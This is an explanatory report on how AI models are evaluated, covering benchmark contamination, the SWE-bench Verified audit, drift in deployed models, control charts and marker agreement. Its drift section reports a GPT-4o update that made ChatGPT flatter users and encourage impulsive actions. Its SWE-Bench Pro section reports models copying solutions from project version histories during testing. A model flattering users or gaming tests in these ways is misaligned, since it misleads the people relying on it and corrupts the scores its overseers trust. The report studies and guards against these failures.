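In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) developed a subtler test for memorised text. They give a model the start of a text and ask for the next word, once with similar texts placed before it and once without. The extra texts usually help if the passage is new, but they tend to disrupt a passage the model has memorised. On a patent text from a small model's training data, adding them improved its predictions at 2 positions and worsened them at 11. On a newer patent, its predictions improved at 10 positions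 and got worse at 1.

On 11 open models, the method scored a randomly chosen dataset from the training data higher than an unseen one about 95% of the time. Older methods that also rely only on outputs did so 56% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the unseen texts were newer than the models, so some of the difference could come from changes in subject or style. The method is also applied to whole datasets rather than single questions, and the team describes its results for closed commercial models as mainly exploratory.

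A twin test compares a model's scores on the old questions with its scores on newly written ones of the same kind, as the law faculty did, so it needs no access to training data. The best-known twin is GSM1k, which researchers at Scale AI wrote in 2024 to match GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems. But a twin can miss leaked questions. In the MuSR experiment, training on half of the benchmark raised scores on the other half just as much, so a twin in the same format would have shown no drop.

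A related method compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Benchmarks that record when each question appeared, such as LiveCodeBench, make this fairly easy. But newer questions may be harder or cover different subjects, and a developer may add training material from after the stated cutoff. The comparison also has to be redone for each new model, because its training data may include questions that appeared after earlier models' cutoffs.

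Benchmark makers can prepare for leaks by putting a "canary", a random string that appears nowhere else, in every file. Developers can then discard any document that contains the string, and testers can check whether a model can complete it. A model that can was almost certainly trained on one of the files or a copy. Failure to complete the string is only weak evidence that nothing leaked, because the model may have been trained on questions copied without the string or on a blog post about the solution.

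A systematic review of 55 studies, cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, concluded that no detection method is consistently reliable across types of leak, kinds of access and stages of training. When several methods agree, they can make a strong case that a model was trained on a test, but they can't establish that it wasn't.

### What went wrong with SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified had both leaked questions and faulty ones. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept the 500 that seemed sound as SWE-bench Verified.

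In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's staff investigated whether the remaining failures were the models' fault and published their findings in February as *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Of these problems, 59.4% had serious faults. Some tests required details that were not in the bug report. One required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

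The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because a model struggled with them. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives its own earlier estimate of 5% to 10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

To check whether models had seen the problems in training, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Given only a problem's ID number, Gemini recited the description and the fix. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the staff considered almost impossible. In one case, it correctly recalled in its reasoning which release of the software had introduced an option that the hidden tests required.

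This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the material. But OpenAI didn't say how many of the 500 problems had leaked or how many points the leaks added to scores. A library's release history is also a legitimate thing for a programmer to know, even if here it revealed the answer.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. Anthropic later reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, so the model must have passed the tests for more than half of the 82 faulty problems. It could have memorised the answers, or it could be good at guessing what a project's maintainers would want. Anthropic compared scores without the problems its models might have memorised, and argued that leaks did not explain the improvement.

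OpenAI suggested replacing it with SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. The best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of those problems were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. Besides tests that rejected correct fixes, this benchmark also had tests so lax that they accepted incomplete ones.

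Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories during the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Testers can prevent this copying by deleting the history and blocking access to GitHub, which hosts the code, as the Center for AI Safety does for its own runs in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Epoch AI takes similar precautions with SWE-bench Verified.

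### Whether rankings survive

Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), and has studied why they drove progress despite their flaws. He and others argue that a ranking can stay informative even when the absolute scores do not. If two models can solve 60% and 65% of the questions, and each has memorised the answers to a random fifth of the test, they score 68% and 72%, so both scores are too high but the better model still ranks first.

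The best evidence for this view comes from *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025). They had a language model write five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 questions from six benchmarks, then tested 34 models on them. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases than on the original questions (28 of the 34 on MMLU, for example), but their ranking hardly changed. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, was above 0.9 for every benchmark, which means that at most about one pair of models in 20 switched places. Similarly, in Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), the same four models led on the new benchmark as on SWE-bench Verified, although the top scores were around 23% on SWE-Bench Pro and above 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

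Neither result is conclusive. The 34 models' average scores ranged from 24%, for models that were guessing, to 87%, so almost any test would put most pairs of them in the right order. A buyer is more likely to be choosing among models like the top five, which were within 4 points of each other. It is also unclear whether leaks caused the drop in scores. Lunardi and colleagues suspect they did because scores seemed to drop more on older benchmarks, but that pattern was not statistically significant. If a leak has taught a model an answer that it still gives when the question is reworded, the original and paraphrased rankings will both be wrong in the same way.

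Rankings are also reliable only if all the models have had similar help. If the 65% model has memorised nothing, it loses to the 60% model, whose score memorisation raises to 68%. Even equal exposure may not make rankings reliable. In Singh's experiment, both models were guessing until they saw the answers. Afterwards Gemma led on SQL and Mistral on Python, though the differing settings may explain some of that. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt themselves found that unequal practice can distort comparisons, and proposed giving every model the same practice before testing it.

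A public test can therefore still separate models that are far apart, especially if they date from the same period and rank in the same order on a second test. It can also reveal weakness, provided the answer key is right, because a model that fails a question after seeing the answer probably can't solve it. But a score of 80% doesn't show that a model can do 80% of such tasks, so a hospital shouldn't use it to decide whether a system meets a minimum standard. A lead of 2 or 3 points over another model also means little.

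Comparisons over time, like the law faculty's, are particularly vulnerable, because a newer model has had longer to absorb an old test.

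## Do models already in use change enough to need retesting?

Leaked questions distort comparisons between old and new models. Retesting a single product over time has a different weakness, because the product may change under the same name. Most systems seem to stay much the same for months, but some changes have been large, and developers have missed several of them in their own tests.

### What can change under one name

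As the law faculty's example showed, a developer can replace the model snapshot, rewrite the hidden instructions or tighten a filter without renaming the product, and the correct answers to the test questions can change too. GPT-4o received five major updates in the year after its launch in ChatGPT in May 2024, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents from 2025 in which the public version of Grok, the assistant on the social network X, ran on altered instructions. Grok's developer blamed two on rogue employees and one on a faulty update.

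An assistant that searches the web depends on which pages the search engine returns that day, and one that uses other tools depends on those tools. The serving software can also change. Chauvin and colleagues mention that providers might move a model to different chips, store its weights with fewer digits to save money, or switch to a lighter model when traffic is heavy.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

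The best-known study of drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI offered developers both snapshots of each model, so the researchers could ask each one the same questions. The study therefore measures the effect of an update and can't show whether a fixed snapshot drifts.

The first version of the paper covered four tasks, and its result on prime numbers became famous. GPT-4 was asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and it was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported.

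But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised this objection in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested the same snapshots on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. In their view, neither version could do the task, and only the answer each usually gave had changed. They distinguish a model's capabilities, which come mostly from long, expensive initial training, from its behaviour, which developers regularly adjust with cheaper training afterwards.

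The revised paper has eight tasks and adds 500 composites to the primes. On the combined set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 labeled about 99% of the numbers composite, so its 51% is no better than guessing.

The 84% is weaker evidence of real skill than it looks, because these composites were easier than the ones in the objection. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About two-thirds of those are even or end in 5, so a rule that calls such numbers composite and everything else prime would also score about 84%. The revised figures are therefore compatible with the objection, though they don't prove that GPT-4 was following such a rule. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March answers and found the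 reasoning mostly sound, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the model listed the possible factors without dividing by them.

People who relied on the old behaviour still had a problem, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept. In the programming test, Chen and colleagues asked for code only and submitted the replies to an automatic judge. The share that passed fell from 52% to 10% because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks that the judge couldn't run. With the marks removed, the pass rate rose from 52% to 70%. A company that fed the replies straight into its software would have seen many more failures, even though a person copying code from the chat window would have got better results.

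Some other changes were also mainly in whether the model answered or how it formatted its answers. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of opinion-survey questions in March and 22.1% in June. Its score on questions from a US medical licensing exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so the update corrected some errors and introduced others.

A standing assessment can guard against these misreadings fairly easily. It can balance the correct answers between yes and no, so that a habit of giving one answer doesn't raise the score. It can also keep every raw reply and grade format separately from content.

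### What developers' own tests missed

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and released the update based on the other results. Within two days, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the hidden instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, April 28.

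OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the fault, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If so, the trial with users was a poor check, because it also measured approval. More frequent testing with the same mathematics and programming questions would not have helped either. The people who came closest to catching the fault before release did so by talking to the model and using their judgement.

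Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults in the software that served Claude in August and September 2025. The first, from August 5, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The second, from August 25, was a faulty setting on some servers that produced stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and obvious errors in code. The third, in the software that compiles the model's code for Google's chips, sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration.

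Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic had trouble telling these complaints from the usual ones and did not start investigating until late in the month. Its own evaluations had not detected the problem, partly because they were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

The routing fault was hard to detect. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, so a model that normally scores 85% would have lost only 0.7 points even if every affected answer had been wrong. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. If those answers were, say, 20 points less accurate than usual, the average score would have dropped by about 3 points. The fault also tended to keep sending the same user to the wrong machines, so an outside tester might have encountered it throughout a round or not at all. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations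 and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

In March and April 2026, Anthropic had a similar problem with its programming assistant, Claude Code. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the problem to three changes, none of which altered a model's weights.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | March 4 to April 7 | Users found the assistant less intelligent |
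| Bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetful and repetitive work |
| Instruction to keep messages short | April 16 to April 20 | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

The company's evaluations did not reproduce the complaints at first. The deletion bug appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, which rarely happens in an automated test. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, and staff found the 3% drop only when they ran a broader set of evaluations. None of the three problems affected developers who used Anthropic's API, which lets their own programs send requests to the models, so a tester who used only the API could not have found them.

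Outside testers have produced more tentative evidence. In a trial of GardenBench from July 20 to 28, 2026, Cummins-Mburu and colleagues saw signs that GPT-5.6 Sol had got worse within days. On July 29, OpenAI reported that it had changed the model after release. The timing is suggestive, but a daily run has only about a hundred tests. In August, the three best models frequently swapped places, which can easily happen by chance with so few tests.

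Developers' public notices don't always make clear whether a model has changed enough to need retesting. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), posted on October 27, reported a potential issue with the model but didn't specify whether it concerned the quality of the answers or only their speed.

### How often systems change

These cases came to light because something went wrong, so they don't show how common changes are. Chauvin and colleagues collected better evidence by monitoring 189 endpoints (models as served by particular companies) every hour for more than four months in 2025. Each time, they sent the letter "x" and asked for one token, a word or piece of a word, and the probabilities the model gave to the most likely options. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, but a lasting shift suggests that someone has altered the model or the software.

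The method detected 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of these involved models with openly available weights, which many companies host. It detected none on the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI itself, but these were observed for only 6.9 endpoint-years in total, so the true rate could be as high as one change per endpoint every two or three years. The method does not measure whether a change made the answers better or worse. It also covers only APIs that return probabilities, and chat assistants may change more often.

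From August to October 2025, Tschisgale and Wulff (*Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, 2026) gave a dated GPT-4o snapshot the same physics problem ten times every three hours, 6,930 times in all. They found no significant trend. Chauvin and colleagues were monitoring the same snapshot in those months and detected no change either.

However, Tschisgale and Wulff did find regular ups and downs, which accounted for about 20% of the variation in the averaged scores. They attribute these to a daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends, perhaps because of server load. Chauvin and colleagues would probably have missed such a rhythm, since they compared one full day with the next. But the evidence is thin. It comes from one problem and one model, there was no peak at exactly 24 hours, and one of the two peaks expected on either side was at 30.9 hours instead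 of 28. Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand or the time of day. Until someone repeats the experiment with more tasks, testers can reduce the effect of any such rhythm on their comparisons by spreading each round over the same hours and weekdays.

In a shorter check, *Agents of Discovery* (2025) also found that GPT-4.1's average results on a data-analysis task stayed fairly stable over five days, although the model responded faster at the weekend.

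Al-waqeerah, Bashah and colleagues (2026), in *AI in respiratory care*, tested six chat systems, including ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 3, on chronic lung disease. From December 4 to 10, 2025, they put the same 90 questions to every system each day through its public website. Sixty questions had a single right answer, and the other 30 asked for an explanation, which the researchers graded for quality. No system's results changed significantly over the week. Gemini 3 varied most on the 60 single-answer questions, getting five more right on its best day than on its worst.

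This is good evidence that the systems' performance did not change sharply from day to day. The study would have detected a drop as large as GPT-4's on prime numbers, but it could easily have missed a smaller change, because a system that gets 94% right has a standard error of about 3 points on 60 questions. The statistical test also treated repeated answers to the same question as independent. The daily totals varied only about two-thirds as much as that assumption implies, so a test that compared the answers question by question would have been more sensitive.

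A week is also too short to show how often systems change. Observing six systems for seven days gives about 0.12 system-years of data. At the rate Chauvin and colleagues found, the expected number of changes in that time is 0.1, so the study would most likely have found none even if every system changed about once a year. With only one Monday and one Sunday, the study also can't distinguish a weekly pattern from a trend.

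In *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment*, Sahu (2026) also advises researchers to record the exact model version and date, but testers can't always see the version. In the respiratory study, two of the six websites, Grok and Manus, didn't show one.

### Detecting a change with a control chart

A control chart is a tool from factory quality control that helps people decide when a change is large enough to investigate. The tester plots the score from each round and draws limits above and below the usual score, or baseline. Scores within the limits are treated as noise. The limits are usually three standard errors ("three sigma") from the baseline. For a baseline $p$ and $n$ questions, the distance is

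$$L=3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a known baseline of 85% and 400 questions, $L$ is about 5.4 points, so the tester investigates if the score falls below 79.6%. Rearranging the formula gives the number of questions needed for a chosen limit:

$$n=\frac{9\,p(1-p)}{L^2}$$

A limit of 3 points requires 1,275 questions. Halving the limit always takes four times as many.

*Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks* (2022) explains that people usually judge a chart by its average run length, which is how long it takes on average to give a false alarm or to detect a real change. Three-sigma limits produce a false alarm about once in 370 rounds, which is roughly once a year for a daily test and once in seven years for a weekly one. A tester who keeps separate weekly charts for 20 subjects can expect almost three false alarms a year.

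The price of so few false alarms is that the chart misses many real changes:

| Questions per round | Limit | Chance of flagging a 3-point drop | Chance of flagging a 10-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.7 points | about 3% | about 45% |
| 400 | 5.4 points | about 11% | about 98% |
| 1,275 | 3 points | about 50% | nearly 100% |

These chances apply to a single round. If the true drop exactly equals the limit, the measured drop has only an even chance of crossing it. To detect a 3-point drop nine times out of ten in one round, the tester needs about 2,700 questions.

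The formula also assumes that the tester knows the baseline exactly. If the baseline comes from a single earlier round of 400 questions, it is as uncertain as the new score, and the limit widens to 7.6 points. Running the test several times at the start largely solves this and also shows how much the scores vary. They may vary less than the formula predicts when the questions stay the same, as in the respiratory study, or more if the time of day affects them.

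How often to test depends on how long faults last. The GPT-4o update and the Claude Code instruction each lasted about four days. A monthly test has roughly a 13% chance of falling within a four-day fault, and a weekly test has a 57% chance. A daily test would always fall within one, but with 400 questions a day it would have only a little over a one-in-three chance of flagging a 3-point drop before the fault ended.

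No single schedule works well for both large and small changes. A reasonable compromise is to run 100 to 400 automatically marked questions every day or week to catch sudden failures, and a much larger test a few times a year and after every announced update. Combining the results of several rounds can also reveal smaller drops. If four weekly rounds of 400 questions each come in 3 points low, no single round crosses the limit for an alarm, but the combined result does, because the limit for 1,600 questions is 2.7 points. Chauvin and colleagues suggest trying the CUSUM chart, a more systematic version of this idea that keeps a running total of shortfalls.

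Testers can also use a cheap check to decide when to run an expensive one. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that their one-letter check costs 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for asking the model 100 algebra questions every hour. For APIs that don't return probabilities, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that uses prompts whose likeliest next tokens are almost tied, so even a tiny change in the model visibly shifts its answers. The paper reports tests on 131 endpoints. Neither method can detect a change that affects only the chat assistant built on top of the API.

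After a drop in score raises an alarm, the tester should repeat the round and recheck the answer key. If the drop persists, testing both the product and the API on the same questions can narrow down the cause. If only the product's score has fallen, as one would expect in the Claude Code case, the cause is probably its instructions, settings or tools.

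## Why involve several disciplines, and how do they mark together?

A score can stay steady on a control chart and still measure the wrong thing. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, describe a program that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-ray images very accurately. It had learned to spot chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, because most of the X-rays of collapsed lungs showed one. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains, but repeating the original test would have kept producing the same high score.

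A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where testers cannot observe a trait such as personality directly and have to look for indirect evidence. They ask whether the questions cover every important part of the ability (content validity), whether scores predict later performance (predictive validity), and whether the test resembles real use (ecological validity).

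They also compare tests with one another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of MATH, FrontierMath and AIME. If all three measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should rise and fall together, which is called convergent validity. A test also needs discriminant validity, which means that its scores should not closely follow measures of something unrelated. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point to a failure of discriminant validity in which scores on some mathematics tests correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data.

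### From a score to a claim

Suppose the new model answered 81% of the law faculty's questions correctly, and the faculty wants to conclude that tenants can rely on it for advice. A tenancy lawyer has to confirm that the questions cover the issues tenants have trouble with, such as deposits and eviction notices, and that the answer key is right. Someone trained in measurement has to check that there are enough questions and that the marks are consistent. Someone who knows the setting, such as a housing adviser, has to say whether tenants describe their problems the way the questions do.

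The claim fails if any of these is missing. For example, a legally correct test with precise scores is of little use if real tenants forget to mention the date on the eviction notice and the assistant doesn't ask for it. Chouldechova, Atalla and Barocas (2024) argue in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* that evaluators must define the context of use and the metric as carefully as the concept.

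Some people have two of these kinds of knowledge, and a few may have all three, but no discipline trains its members in all of them. How much this matters depends on the claim. A daily check of a model's arithmetic, for example, does not need a sociologist. Wallach and colleagues accept that an evaluator can follow their method without consulting social scientists or anyone else, but they recommend consulting social scientists when the concept is closely tied to people and society, especially when the stakes are high.

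### What each discipline contributes

Wallach and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, borrow a framework from political science that separates deciding what to measure from deciding how to measure it. Their running example is a test of whether a model's output demeans social groups. The evaluators start with a broad idea that people understand in many ways, then narrow it to an explicit definition that names the groups and lists language patterns to look for, such as comparing people to animals. After settling the definition, they write instructions for the markers and a procedure for adding up the marks, and apply both to a sample of outputs.

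The written definition lets people who can't read code argue about the important choices, which would otherwise be hidden in the software and the markers' instructions. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) say that writing such a definition is a missing step in evaluation, partly because it takes so much thought and time. They have tried using AI to help draft it.

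Each discipline tends to catch different errors. A radiologist looking through the X-rays would probably have asked why so many of the collapsed lungs had already been treated. A statistician would object to ranking two models on a 2-point gap over 200 questions, and would ask where the questions came from. AIME, for example, is a school mathematics competition that forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score doesn't show how well a model handles awkward numbers.

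Social scientists have long experience of measuring things people disagree about, such as ideology or democracy. Wallach and colleagues discuss two widely used tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, whose makers gave only a broad definition of a stereotype. The paid online workers who helped build the tests had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation counts as a stereotype. If they disagree, the score mixes two concepts.

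Software engineers check that the program does what the definition requires. Wallach and colleagues give the example of a bug that leaves one of the language patterns out of the total. A sociologist could approve every line of the definition without noticing the bug.

Users and other people affected by the system know what happens outside the test. Someone with a disability might point out that the definition omits the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational", which an outsider could take for praise. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that writes working code that people often misunderstand and misuse. An engineer's automatic test would pass that code. Once users report the problem, the evaluators can add a test of how readable the code is.

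Weidinger and colleagues also show why one method may not be enough to assess a single concept. Evaluators studying misinformation can check a model's statements against the facts, but they need experiments with people to find out whether anyone believes the false ones. To learn how false statements spread, they have to study the wider systems in which people use the model.

### What reviews of existing tests found

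*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review of construct validity in this field. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. Twenty-nine experts then read the remaining 522 papers and kept 445, all of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

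| What the benchmark papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others of its kind | 35.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Of the definitions the papers did give, 47.8% were of contested concepts such as "harmlessness". Bean and colleagues found weaknesses in almost every paper. Their advice includes defining the ability first, sampling questions deliberately, and studying the errors models make.

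The percentages are approximate because reviewers with the same list of questions often disagreed about what a paper had done. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement after correction for chance averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences. All 29 reviewers specialized in machine learning or language processing, so they could more easily tell that a paper offered no argument for its benchmark's validity than judge whether a medical benchmark's questions reflect medicine.

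Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed about 100 publications criticising benchmarks, written between 2014 and 2024 by authors in fields including linguistics, economics, philosophy and sociology. They grouped the criticisms into nine areas. One criticism is that testers treat the result of a single evaluation as a lasting fact about a model. Another is that tests ignore the people who will use the results. In one study they cite, researchers compared the available clinical benchmarks with the tasks for which clinicians wanted AI help. Most of the benchmarks did not meet the clinicians' needs, and no benchmark existed for the tasks they most urgently wanted help with.

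Eriksson and colleagues found their papers by starting from well-known critiques and following citations, so their review can't be used to estimate how often the problems it describes occur. Weidinger and colleagues cite a count for one problem, reporting that by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI considered how people interact with the system.

Together, these papers make a good case that many tests have faults that someone from another discipline could have spotted. None of them compares tests built by mixed teams with tests built by one profession, so the argument for mixed teams is an inference from these faults. The inference is still fairly persuasive, because in examples like the chest drains it is easy to see who would have noticed the problem.

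### How a panel marks answers

When answers have no single correct form, the panel needs a shared rubric. In *Language-dependent variation in observed mechanistic performance of web-enabled large language models*, for example, Hu, Mei and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to mark explanations of how immune cells behave in the gut, airways and urinary tract. The clinicians gave each answer 0 to 4 points on six criteria, including factual accuracy, completeness and whether the answer expressed the right amount of certainty. The rubric described every point on the scale. For instance, a 2 meant partly correct with important gaps, and a 3 meant largely correct with only minor omissions or overstatement.

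Separate criteria can show that a fluent answer is strong in one respect and weak in another, which a single overall mark would hide. In this study, the three weaker models averaged about 3 out of 4 for factual accuracy but under 2 for explaining how different cells affect each other.

**Hiding the model's identity.** Markers who know which company made a model may expect too much or too little of it. Assessors should therefore remove names and shuffle the order of the answers. They should also change the labels from question to question, since a marker who has decided that "Model A" is weak may let that opinion affect later marks. An experienced marker may still recognise a model by its style or usual layout.

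Two assessors should mark each answer without seeing each other's marks. Averaging their marks reduces random error by about 30%, and differences between the marks show which criteria are unclear. The assessors should keep their original marks even if they later discuss them, because agreement reached in discussion is not evidence of how clear the rubric was.

**Settling disagreements.** Hu and colleagues averaged the two marks, which is reasonable when the marks are close. But an average of 12 could come from marks of 11 and 13 or from 4 and 20. For large gaps, a third marker can decide, or the two can discuss the answer and record their reasons. Yes-or-no criteria need a rule for combining the marks. *Tiny Moves* (2026) counted an error only if both experts had flagged it. If each marker independently notices 80% of the real errors, this rule keeps 64% of them, whereas counting any error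 that either marker flags keeps 96%. The looser rule lets in more false alarms, but it suits a test where a missed error could hurt someone.

**Checking for growing strictness.** The international network of government evaluators advises using the same markers and rubrics throughout, but markers can still become stricter as better models raise their expectations. To check for this, assessors can mix some of last year's answers in with the new ones without telling the markers which are which. Suppose the markers now give 50 old answers an average of 15 out of 24, compared with 16 a year ago. If the change in marks for individual answers has a standard deviation of 3 points, the average change has a standard error of about 0.4, so a 1-point drop is probably real. A new model that scores the same as last year's has then improved by about a point. The assessors should publish both the raw and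 the adjusted scores.

### How far do markers agree?

The simplest measure is the share of answers on which two markers give the same verdict, but this can be misleading when one verdict is much more common. Suppose two lawyers each mark the same 100 answers as pass or fail:

| | Second lawyer passes | Second lawyer fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First lawyer passes** | 70 | 10 |
| **First lawyer fails** | 10 | 10 |

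They agree on 80 answers, and each passes 80. But two people who passed 80% of answers at random would also agree quite often. They would both pass an answer 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both fail it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), which makes 68% altogether. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the markers actually filled:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.80-0.68}{1-0.68}=0.375$$

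Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0.375 is poor for a test that people will rely on. It is low because, as the table shows, both lawyers failed only 10 of the 30 answers that at least one of them failed. If each had passed 50 answers instead and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.6.

When nearly every answer passes, a few disagreements can push kappa close to zero even if the markers are careful. Assessors should therefore publish the whole table along with the kappa.

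Plain kappa also counts every disagreement equally, which makes little sense on a graded scale. Weighted kappa can penalise a disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a model judge and a group of experts gave the same mark on a five-level scale only 66.7% of the time, but their weighted kappa was 0.84 because most of the gaps were small.

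For panels with more than two markers, or where different people mark different answers, assessors often use Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between marks given to the same answer, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between marks picked at random from the whole set. For numerical marks, disagreement is usually the squared difference between two marks. Alpha is 1 when the markers always agree and about 0 when two marks for the same answer are no closer than two marks picked at random.

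None of these statistics can show that the marks are right. Three lawyers who have all missed a change in the law would agree that an outdated answer is correct.

### A panel that couldn't compare languages

Hu and colleagues followed most of this advice, but their design still had a serious problem. On August 1, 2026, they put 24 questions to five chat systems in English, Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and Japanese, which produced 480 answers. Twenty senior clinicians marked the answers over the following week without knowing which system wrote each one. Every answer received two marks, and overall alpha was 0.709, which is fairly good.

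But each language had its own panel:

| Panel | Markers | Average score out of 24 | Alpha | Average gap between two marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4 | 16.8 | 0.856 | 2.3 points |
| Simplified Chinese | 8 | 13.2 | 0.305 | 5.2 points |
| Traditional Chinese | 6 | 15.7 | 0.735 | 1.9 points |
| Japanese | 2 | 22.2 | 0.487 | 0.6 points |

The Japanese answers scored 9 points higher than the Simplified Chinese ones. The systems may have written better answers in Japanese, or the two Japanese markers may have been more generous. Nobody marked in both languages, so these explanations can't be separated using the data. Hu and colleagues recognise this and don't draw conclusions from the raw differences.

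The table also shows why a single alpha can mislead. The Japanese markers were usually within a point of each other, but they gave nearly every answer a high score, so even small gaps were large compared with the spread of their marks and lowered their alpha. The overall alpha, in contrast, overstates agreement. Both marks for an answer came from the same panel, so differences in strictness between panels look like agreement between markers. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that subtracting each panel's average from its marks would lower alpha from 0.71 to about 0.56.

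To compare the systems across languages anyway, Hu and colleagues rescaled each marker's scores:

$$z=\frac{x-\bar{x}_r}{s_r}$$

Here $x$ is a score, and $\bar{x}_r$ and $s_r$ are the average and standard deviation of all the scores that marker gave. A $z$ of 1 means one standard deviation above the marker's own average. This removes differences in generosity, but it also removes any real difference in quality between the languages, because every marker's average becomes zero. Rescaling also stretches small differences relative to large ones. The gap between the best and worst systems was 2 points in Japanese and 12.5 in English before rescaling, and 1.95 and 2.34 after it.

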